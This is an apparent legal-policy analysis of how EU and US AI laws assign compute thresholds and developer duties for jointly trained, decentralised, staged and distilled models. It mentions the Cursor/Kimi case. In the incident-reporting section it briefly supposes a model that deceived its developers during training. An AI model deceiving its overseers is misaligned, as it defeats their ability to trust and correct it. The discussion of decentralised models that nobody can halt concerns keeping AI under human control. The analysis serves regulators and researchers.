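Pluralis proposes models that belong to their contributors in proportion to the compute each supplied (Long 2024, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*). Contributors would receive credentials for using the model and could pass them on to paying customers. The credentials would be worth little if someone could take a complete copy of the model elsewhere, so the design requires that nobody can extract one.

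*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep anyone from assembling a working copy of the whole model. Dividing the model isn't enough, because someone might collect its parts over time, so the system keeps changing neighbouring parts in ways that cancel out. In a much simplified example, one part multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 5, for a total of 15. The system doubles the 3 to 6 and halves the 5 to 2.5, and the total is still 15. But anyone who combines the new 6 with the old 5 gets 30. The real design uses random matrices instead of a factor of 2.

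The method left the output of two small language models, the larger with about a billion parameters, practically unchanged after 10,000 such changes. The researchers needed at least 60% as much training data to repair a model assembled from mismatched parts as to train one from scratch. The protection assumes that no participant has a large share of the machines. Pluralis had a large share in its 2026 run, so that run doesn't show that a model can exist without anyone being able to assemble it.

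Dividing a model among contributors doesn't always have this aim. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tested a design on a small scale in which each worker trains one block, but a coordinator can assemble the blocks. Whoever has the assembled model can then be the controller. Larger models may become divisible too, since Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports an early training run of a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 stages.

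Suppose 10,000 equal contributors trained a model using 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, none of them could obtain the complete weights, and no organisation coordinated the run. No known run has been like this, but the case is useful for testing the three rules.

| Rule | Result for the hypothetical run |
|---|---|
| Full attribution | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP toward all 10,000 contributors, or toward nobody if each contribution is too small to count |
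| Proportional attribution | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP toward each, so nobody is above 10^26 |
| Control-based attribution | Nobody, unless some group can make decisions about the model |

Voting doesn't solve the problem if ownership is widely spread. In another IFRS 11 example, two parties have 35% of the votes each, many small holders have the rest, and decisions need a majority. The two large parties have joint control only if the contract requires both to agree. With 10,000 equal owners, there is no large party. If the run counted toward everyone whose vote might be decisive, it would count toward all 10,000, including people who had lent a single machine.

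The duties would also be hard to carry out. No one could halt such a model alone, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". Long argues that openness and shared governance would still make these models safer overall than those of a few large companies. Openness might well help outsiders notice a danger, but it wouldn't give any of them the power to withdraw the model. Kryś and colleagues are more worried, because a fully decentralised network might offer no obvious point at which to intervene. Reporting could also fail, because there may be nobody in this run who knows the total compute. Existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, as Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

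Even so, somebody has to write the software, choose the model's design and data, and invite the first contributors. Until the run starts, those organizers can still change the plan or drop it, so a regulator could attribute the planned compute to them, as it would for partners who have signed an agreement but not begun training. The organizers could then test early versions and build in a way to stop the run. If they gave up control at launch, attributing the run to them would still identify who was responsible for starting it, but they might be unable to stop it.

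## How AI laws identify the developer of a joint model

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between full, proportional and control-based attribution. The main AI laws count compute by model, so they don't divide a joint run's total among the partners. The difficulty is working out who has to meet the legal duties.

The table compares the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. None of their definitions contains a formula for dividing compute among partners. New York's act uses the term "pro rata shares" only for the regulator's costs, which large developers have to cover.

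| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a model (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Responsible party | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Whoever trained it or initiated its training | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Definition refers to the compute that the party itself used | No | Yes | Yes | No |
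| Size test for the heavier duties | None | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Same as SB 53 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months |
| Research exemption | Models solely for scientific research | None in the definitions | New York universities' academic research; the Empire AI consortium | None in the definitions |

### The provider under the EU AI Act

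Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. A partner that supplied most of the chips is therefore not a provider if it never places the model on the market. The Act has no lesser category for such partners either. The European Commission's published answers to common questions explain that the rules on general-purpose models cover only providers, while the rules on AI systems also cover importers, distributors and deployers.

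Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, for instance as a download or through an online service. The European Commission's guidelines also count internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential for providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

The guidelines give four examples of who the provider is. A company that develops a model and markets it is the provider. If a company has another firm develop a model and then markets it, the provider is the company, not the firm that trained it. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. When a consortium has a model developed for it and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but might be the consortium itself. The Commission decides which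 of the two is the provider case by case.

As the example of the commissioned model shows, provider status under the Act depends little on who did the training. According to the European Commission, the organisation that trains a model may not be the one in charge of its development contractually, economically or technically. Provider status depends on whose authority the training takes place under, and contracts are one factor in deciding this. An operator that works for a fee would therefore usually not have the provider's duties, although it would normally count as a participant under the test proposed earlier.

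In the running example, A is the provider if it sells the model in the EU under its own name, and the relevant figure is the full 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. B and university C have no provider duties. Control-based attribution gives the same result, but it is based on A's ability to withhold the weights, whereas A is the provider because it markets the model.

The two approaches can identify different providers. Suppose A keeps the weights of a jointly developed model on its own machines and B sells access to the model in Europe under B's brand. B seems to fit the definition because it helped develop the model and markets it under its own name. But under the guidelines, a developer that first supplies a model to another company in the EU is also the provider, and A's supply to B might count as that first supply.

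A's contract could also make B the provider. Under the guidelines, this would happen if A supplied the model to B outside the EU and clearly ruled out any distribution or use in the EU, and B then built the model into a product for the European market.

The guidelines mention control of the weights only in a footnote about customers who fine-tune a developer's model over the internet. In this arrangement, the customer sends training examples, and the developer's machines adjust weights that the customer never receives. The footnote suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the customer modified the model. The amount of compute then helps determine whether the modifier becomes a provider. The Commission could sensibly consider control of the weights when choosing among the members of a consortium too, but the guidelines don't extend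 it to them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the interpretation of the Act on which the Commission will base its enforcement. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and its page for them listed no revised version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these are probably wrong dates for the 2025 text, because Mayer Brown describes the same criterion of 10^23 FLOP. The EU amended the Act itself in July 2026, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model.

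### A consortium with no legal personality

Many research consortia exist only as an agreement among their members. They can't own property, sign contracts or be sued in their own name. Suppose A, B and university C work in this way on a project called Alder, which A coordinates, and release the model in the EU under that name.

Alder itself might be the provider. The Act's definition covers natural and legal persons, public authorities, agencies and any "other body", which may be broad enough for an unincorporated group. The Commission's guidelines allow for a consortium to be the provider and don't require it to have legal personality.

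Alder would be an awkward provider, though. If it were based outside the EU, it would have to appoint a representative there, and someone would have to sign the appointment on its behalf. It would also be hard to fine. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover. Alder has no turnover, so it would presumably face at most €15 million, and it has no bank account to pay from. If A were the provider and had a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

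This is a good practical reason to choose the coordinator. But the Act's definition requires the provider to market the model under its *own* name, and this model carries the project's. The Commission could argue that A uses the project's name on behalf of all the partners and so treats it as its own. That seems reasonable, but A could challenge it in court, where the guidelines would not be binding.

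The usual answer, that the coordinator is the provider, also works badly if the coordinator has little power over the model. If university C organised the meetings and wrote the reports while A kept the weights, C would be the obvious provider under the guidelines but could not secure or withdraw the model. Under a case-by-case assessment, A could be treated as the provider instead. It would help if the partners' agreement specified who markets the model and under what name, and gave that party access to the weights.

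Applying the law to BLOOM involves several uncertain steps. The model is above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If BLOOM is one of those models, its provider would normally be Hugging Face as the leading coordinator, although the model was released under BigScience's name.

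It is less clear whether the Act covers BLOOM at all. The Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and a volunteer project may not have supplied its model in the course of a commercial activity. But the licence lets companies build products on BLOOM, and Hugging Face is a company. The case for exempting BLOOM seems stronger than it would be for a similar model that a company released to attract customers, but neither case is certain.

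### Notifying the Commission before training ends

The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve computing power well in advance. Providers submit the estimate to two significant figures, with an explanation of their method, through the Commission's online platform, EU SEND.

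At a steady pace, the run in the example would pass 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day. But the partners plan from the start to use 18 times that amount, so the two weeks begin when they make the estimate, not on day six.

A single company that reserves all the chips can easily make this estimate, but in a joint run each partner may reserve its own, and the coordinator knows the total only if the others report their plans. Suppose a consortium plans a run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and doesn't notify anyone. After a month, a new partner offers chips for another 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the others accept. The expected total is now 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, even though the compute used so far is far below the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers whose first estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring both actual and expected compute. A coordinator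 can do this only if the agreement requires the partners to send it regular figures and announce changes.

Placing a model on the market is half of what makes someone a provider, but the duty to notify also applies before that happens. During training, the Commission therefore has to look for the party that will market the model. The partners' agreement is the natural evidence, as it is for control of the weights before delivery. If the agreement doesn't identify that party, the coordinator would be the safest party to send the notification. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider.

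### Who "trained" a model under US law

California and New York identify the developer by who trains the model rather than who puts it on the market. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York borrowed this approach when it amended the RAISE Act. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The federal bill uses almost the same words as the California and New York laws.

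No court or regulator appears to have decided how these words apply to a joint run, so what follows is interpretation.

The definitions don't limit a model to one developer. They refer to "a person" who has trained it, and more than one person can fit that description. If engineers from A and B ran the training together, it would be natural to say that both trained the model, which would make each a developer of the whole model, much as under full attribution. The case for calling University C a developer is weaker if it only made its chips available, since people don't usually describe renting out a machine as training a model.

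The word "initiated" could refer to a developer that has started a training run but not finished it, so that the law applies before the model is complete. It could also refer to a party that causes somebody else to train a model, such as a company that orders a model and pays for it. The second reading fits ordinary usage, since a company that commissions a building has initiated its construction. It also prevents a loophole, because a large company could otherwise avoid having any duties by hiring a small contractor to do the training. A foundation that funds researchers and lets them choose the model has a better case than the commissioning company that it did not initiate the training.

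If both readings are right, the operator and the commissioning party are both frontier developers. In the EU, by contrast, a company that orders a model and markets it normally counts as the developer instead of the firm that trained it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". The Alder project could therefore be a frontier developer under New York's law without being a company. The California definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces don't include one for "person".

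New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state. If C's machines were in New York and all of A's and B's were in Texas, the model would still have been developed partly in New York. The law would then apply to the whole model, and A and B could have duties under it.

### Whose computing power counts

Both state laws also require that the model be one "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. In the running example, A might argue that it used only its own 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and B and C could argue the same about their smaller parts. If those arguments succeeded, a model above 10^26 FLOP would have no frontier developer. Proportional attribution produces the same result, although neither legislature set out to adopt it.

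The argument is probably wrong. The laws measure the threshold by the computing power that went into the model, including later fine-tuning, and don't mention shares. The words "intends to use" suggest that the condition is meant to cover runs still in progress. A also used all the chips in the ordinary sense, because its model needed every partner's part of the calculation. A court would presumably be reluctant to accept a reading that left nobody legally responsible for a frontier model.

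Under New York's law, if A, B and C form a group acting in concert, the group is also a person, and it used all 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. In California, the answer depends more on what "used" means.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids most of this difficulty. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. That quantity is the computing power used in the training as a whole rather than by any one partner. The states could remove the ambiguity by adopting this wording, or by stating that a person who trains a model jointly with others uses all the computing power of the training run.

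### Duties that depend on what a developer does

When several frontier developers share a model, their duties can differ. Under the RAISE Act, a frontier developer must publish a short report on a model before or when deploying it, so if only A deploys the model, only A has to publish one. Giving a copy to another party mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, so A and B can exchange checkpoints during the run without having to publish a report.

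The duty to report serious incidents is wider. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report an incident involving one of "its" frontier models. If B trained the model, B could be the first to discover, for example, that it had deceived its developers during training. But B might say that the model stopped being B's when A took the weights. The partners would be safest agreeing that each will report any incident it learns of.

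New York's law lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only against *large* frontier developers, for violations such as failing to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for any harm, so A could point to a mistake by B. If no partner is a large developer, the partners still have duties as frontier developers, but the penalty provision doesn't apply to them.

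### Revenue, affiliates and joint ventures

California and New York use the same revenue test to decide whether a frontier developer is large. The test includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Independent partners don't become affiliates merely by training a model together.

Suppose A had revenue of $400 million last year and B had $300 million. They train a model together, either under a contract or through a new company, N, which has no revenue of its own.

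| Arrangement | Revenue that counts | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One merged company | $700 million | Yes |
| Contract between A and B, each judged separately | A $400 million, B $300 million | No |
| N, in which A has a controlling 60% | N and A together, $400 million | No |
| N, owned half and half, with neither parent in control | N alone, $0 | No |
| New York: A and B as a group acting in concert | Possibly $700 million | Possibly |

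The result depends on what "control" means, and the definitions of these terms in the two state laws don't explain it. If a regulator decided that A and B jointly controlled N, it might add both parents' revenue to N's, for a total of $700 million. The result for a group in New York is also uncertain, because the law doesn't specify whether a group with no income of its own has no revenue or has the revenue of its members.

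The second reading of "initiated" also affects who counts as a large frontier developer. Suppose A had revenue of $600 million and trained the model through N, which neither parent controlled. N would not be a large frontier developer. But if A initiated the training, A is itself a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. Without that reading, A could avoid the heavier duties by using a holder in name only.

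A revenue test doesn't always exempt universities, either. A university with a hospital and a large endowment may have gross revenue well above $500 million, even if it spends little on AI. If it trained a model jointly with a company, it could count as a large frontier developer under California's law.

New York requires large developers to file a statement that would reveal some of these arrangements. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it and file again when ownership of the model changes. If A and B owned N and N counted as a large developer, the list would include both of them, but not partners who had a contract and no shares.

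### Spending in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would add a spending test. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If passed, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50's summary, so its definitions could largely displace those of California and New York.

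Under the bill, a frontier developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and incurred at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures. These expenditures are amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, and they cover all of a company's AI development, not just the model in question. For a *very* large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures.

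This test counts the model's compute in full but splits the project's spending among the partners. Suppose the project in the running example costs $500 million, half for the chips and half for staff, data and experiments. A, B and C pay 50%, 30% and 20%. Each also has other AI spending in the same 36 months, and all have enough revenue.

| Partner | Other AI spending | Part of the joint project | Total | At least $1 billion? |
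|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $700 million | $250 million | $950 million | No |
| B | $600 million | $150 million | $750 million | No |
| C | $20 million | $100 million | $120 million | No |

Training the model used more than 10^26 FLOP, so any partner that trained it or initiated its training is a frontier developer. That partner would have to publish a report if it deployed the model and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But none of the three partners is large, so none has to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit or register with the government. If A had done the same project alone, it would have spent $1.2 billion and all these duties would have applied.

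This is the same threshold problem that proportional attribution has, but in dollars instead of FLOP. It is less serious here because the partners can't escape the basic duties and their other spending still counts. Companies that can fund several large projects would soon pass $1 billion whatever they did jointly. But the problem could matter for medium-sized developers, which have the most reason to pool their resources.

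The result may also depend on who pays the suppliers. Suppose A pays all the project's costs, and B and C then reimburse it for their parts. A has paid $500 million, which brings its total to $1.2 billion. The definition leaves unclear whether A can deduct the reimbursements. If A can't deduct them, it is large, and B's and C's payments to A may also count toward their own totals. The partners could then avoid the heavier duties by each paying suppliers directly, without changing the model or anyone's final cost.

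Equipment B already owns causes a similar problem. The definition counts amounts paid or incurred, regardless of how accountants spread them over later years. If B bought its chips four years ago, the purchase falls outside the 36 months, and B could supply 30% of the computing while adding little more than electricity and maintenance to its total. If B bought them last year to train AI, the whole price could count, perhaps many times the cost of renting chips for this run.

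The bill's definition of an affiliate also has a gap. It refers to control "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill's definition excludes a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. This is almost certainly unintended, but the sponsors would need to correct it because the revenue and spending tests both rely on adding up affiliates' figures.

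New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The chips in the example would cost about $125 million for A, $75 million for B and $50 million for C, so only A would have qualified based on this run alone. If four partners had split the cost equally, each would have paid about $63 million and none would have qualified. The legislature later replaced this test with one based on revenue, which does not depend on how partners split the cost but also does not measure how much a company invests in AI.

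### Regulating companies instead of models

The spending test reflects an argument that lawmakers should regulate companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes this argument and proposes that duties should depend on facts about the developer, such as its total spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, and that some of the risks come from a company's work as a whole. For example, someone could steal the company's research secrets, or the company could use a powerful model internally without releasing it.

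This approach removes much of the attribution problem for companies that the law already covers. If A and B both spend enough to qualify, a regulator can examine how each protects its secrets, tests its models and supervises its staff without first deciding whose 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP it was. Another advantage over control-based attribution is that B can't escape its duties by handing over the weights, because those duties depend on its size.

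The approach is weakest for joint runs. A law based only on company spending would not cover a powerful model built by ten partners that each spent just under the limit. It would need a rule for adding up the partners' spending, which raises the same choices as a compute rule. Adding up everything the partners spend would include work unrelated to the model. A better rule would count the cost of the whole joint project toward each partner, along with that partner's other spending. In the example, A would reach $1.2 billion, B $1.1 billion and C $520 million, so A and B would qualify and C, the university, would not.

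Under a company-based law, some duties still concern a particular model, including testing it, reporting on it and securing its weights. A regulator has to know which of the covered companies is responsible for these duties. If only one partner has the weights, the law would probably need to make that partner responsible for securing them.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by requiring a model above 10^26 operations and then testing the company's size. A statement of support in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises the bill for tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research, because this spares smaller innovators. But a developer has to meet both tests, so the gaps in each remain. A company that spent $5 billion and trained only models below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, and a group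 of smaller companies with one model above that threshold would face only the basic duties.

### Universities and public consortia

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university that trained a commercial product with a company might lose the exemption for that project, and a university in Massachusetts wouldn't have it at all. The Act also unconditionally exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium of universities and research foundations that share a computing centre.

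Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also describes the exemptions as applying to these institutions. The exemptions name organisations rather than models or training runs, so the more natural reading is that they don't cover a company that trains with those organisations. If A trained a model with Empire AI, A would still be a person that had trained a frontier model. This too is an interpretation, and the answer would be less clear if the regulator treated the whole partnership, including its exempt member, as one group acting in concert.

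The exemption doesn't reduce the model's compute either, since the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and doesn't subtract an exempt partner's contribution. Suppose A and Empire AI train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Empire AI supplies 30% of it. The full amount counts, even though A's share of 0.84 × 10^26 is below the threshold. A could again argue that it had "used" only its own share, but the same objections apply. If companies could leave out an exempt partner's compute, they would have a good reason to seek public partners just to stay below the threshold.

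A company could still use such a partnership to avoid a developer's duties in New York. If Empire AI trained the model and the company only gave money and received a copy, the company might have neither trained the model nor initiated its training, in which case nobody would have those duties. Evidence that the company had proposed the project or specified the model would support a finding that it initiated the training.

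The EU's research exemption covers models developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research, whoever trains them. A company could therefore benefit from it by joining a purely scientific project. But if A planned to sell the model, research would no longer be its sole purpose, and the exemption would not apply even with the university involved.

The EU's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and agencies, so a national computing centre that coordinated a consortium and marketed the model could have the same duties as a company. New York's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies fall outside the law even without an exemption. If a company trained a model with a state laboratory in New York, the company might therefore be the only partner with duties, even if the laboratory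 had supplied most of the computing.

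## Models trained in stages by different organisations

Organisations can also train a model one after the other, with one training a base model and another training its finished weights further. The two may never have been in contact, because many developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

Suppose company X trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and company Y trains it further with 3 × 10^25. Y's model then took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total to train. That is above the American threshold of 10^26, although neither company used that much by itself.

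### Joint run or reuse

If X and Y planned both stages together, they carried out one joint run in two parts. If Y merely downloaded and reused X's model, it would be odd to call X a participant in Y's training. Many real cases fall between these two, and a regulator could look at four things to distinguish joint runs from reuse.

The agreement between the companies has to concern the making of the later model, for instance who will train it, on what data, and who will get the result. Accepting a licence is not enough, since everyone who downloads a model does that.

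The best evidence of a joint run is that X and Y directed the training together. For example, Y's engineers may have helped choose X's training data, or X's engineers may have helped set up Y's training. It helps to ask whether X would have trained the same base model if Y had not existed.

The most important fact about a payment is its timing. A company that buys a licence to a finished model is a customer. A company that financed the base model in advance and specified what it should do is closer to a commissioning party. If the base model's developer receives a royalty on sales of a model built from it, the developer has a financial interest in those sales but no say in how the later model is made.

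Exclusive access to a model before its release also suggests a joint run, but a few days' early access shouldn't count if it is only meant to let a cloud company offer the model on launch day.

A workable rule would treat the two stages as one joint run if X and Y agreed on the second stage before X finished the first, or if they directed the second stage together. Otherwise, the second stage would count as reuse of X's model. Partners could try to hide an agreement by publishing the base model and having Y pretend to find it a week later. To detect this, a regulator could check when Y reserved its chips.

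### Cursor, Moonshot and SpaceXAI

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi based on its own tests, which measured, among other things, how well a model predicted Cursor's internal code. Cursor then continued pre-training on data that was mostly code, and afterwards used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions.

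eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection after users noticed references to it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base, which implies that Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot.

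In a reply reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Despite the word "partnership", this looks like reuse. Cursor picked a published model and planned its own training, and neither company's statement suggests that Moonshot directed any of it. The partnership seems to have been about access to the model on Fireworks AI's platform.

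Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5 in May. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a graphic from the launch put Cursor's own training at about 85% of the total compute, or about 5.7 times the base model's share.

Cursor's next project was a joint run. *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using both companies' data and training techniques. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that SpaceX had already obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*).

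SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026), so the former partners are now affiliates. A rule that adds up affiliates' compute no longer has to divide the compute for their new runs between them, but it would still need to specify how to treat Kimi. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor has since told two US House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open models.

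### The one-third rule in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines treat a second organisation's training differently depending on whether that organisation acts on behalf of the original provider. If it does, its training counts as a further stage of the same model, and the original provider remains responsible. Otherwise it is a "downstream modifier", which becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Partners who plan both stages as equals don't fit either description well.

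The indicative test for a significant change is whether the modifier's own training compute exceeds a third of the original model's. Y used 3/8 (37.5%) as much compute as X, so Y becomes a provider if it markets its model in the EU. For Cursor's Composer 2, the ratio was about 300%.

The Commission chose a fraction because a given amount of extra data takes more compute to process in a larger model. In the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, further training normally leaves the number of parameters P unchanged. The test is therefore whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, at least when the further training is of the same kind.

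Using a fraction also makes Y's status depend on how accurately X estimated its compute. If X had actually used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the 30% margin, Y would be at 31.6% and would not be a provider.

When the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The fallback is much stricter for a base as large as X's, because Y would become a provider after adding about 4% of X's compute. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for the original figure, and a base developer that keeps it secret may cause trouble for its users.

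When a developer starts from an existing model or merges several, the guidelines also count the compute that produced the inherited weights towards the new model's cumulative total. Y's total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The Act already presumed that X's model posed systemic risk, so the guidelines presume the same of Y's, and Y must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. If Y's model posed no systemic risk, Y's documentation duties would cover only its own changes and data.

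Counting inherited compute could matter for Composer 2. Composer 2 took about four times as much compute in total as Kimi K2.5, so it passed 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24. With 32 billion active parameters, Kimi K2.5 would have reached that figure after about 13 trillion training tokens. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion, so it is quite possible that Composer 2's total is above the threshold.

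The Commission's preliminary guidelines from April 2025 set fixed compute thresholds for every modifier. They also included a cumulative test, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anyone who took a model without systemic risk and trained it further, bringing its total training compute above 10^25 FLOP, would have been presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

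The final criterion for modifiers has no such test, which leaves a gap. Suppose training the base model took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the modifier added 0.2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier used only 22% as much compute as the base model, which is less than one-third, and the original provider's own model did not pass the threshold. Possibly nobody would have the duties for the modified model. The Commission could still decide that the change in risk was significant, because the one-third test is only indicative.

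The gap can widen when several companies modify a model in turn. If X trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and three independent companies then each added 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would reach 1.52 × 10^26 FLOP, although each company would have added only 30% of X's compute.

### Learning from another model's output

Y could also get some of X's capabilities without using its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. The EU guidelines leave out the compute that trained the teacher, but they count the operations that generated the output unless that output is publicly accessible.

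Suppose Y trains a student from scratch with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on 2 trillion tokens generated by X's model. If X's model has a trillion active parameters, generating those tokens took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (two operations per parameter for each token). Y's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The total would have been 8 × 10^25 FLOP higher if Y had started from X's weights.

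*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student's total if the same developer made both. Its example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek put the model's direct development costs at under $6 million, which left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. The proposal treats formal partners as one developer, so a teacher that one partner trained would count toward another partner's student. Under the EU's approach, partners could keep the teacher's compute out of the student's total by sharing the teacher's output instead of its weights.

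When the teacher and student models come from independent companies, leaving out the teacher's compute seems right. Model output is now all over the internet, and a developer can hardly trace every text in its data to the model that generated it.

### The original run in US law

Under California's SB 53, a model's compute total includes the "original training run" and any later material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The preceding model doesn't have to be the developer's own. Y's model therefore counts as 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model. X's base stays at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Y's additional training doesn't make X a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same wording.

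Y is less clearly a frontier developer in California, because the definition uses the words "has used, or intends to use". Y has a stronger argument than a partner in a joint run that it used only its own compute, since X had finished before Y began. But the law expressly includes the original run in the amount of compute, and that provision would have little effect in a relay if every later developer could exclude the original run. Y's argument is weaker under the federal bill, which doesn't refer to what a developer itself used.

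Neither text sets a minimum for the later developer's contribution. Suppose X's base model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and a student fine-tuned it with 10^20 FLOP. Under a literal reading of either text, the student has trained a frontier model. If the words "has used" exempt the student, they also exempt Y, unless a court finds some other way to distinguish the student from Y.

In California, the word "material" might exclude trivial changes. The federal bill uses "substantial", and defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed* that calls for a new risk assessment. This definition fits Y poorly, because Y changed the model by training it, and X's base model was not a frontier model. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to issue criteria, and these could clear up the question.

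### Exempting open resources

Casper and colleagues propose that developers count the compute behind their own activities, purchases and partnerships, but not the compute behind open resources that they obtain free from others. They argue that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model or dataset, and that anyone can already get what such a resource offers with no effort.

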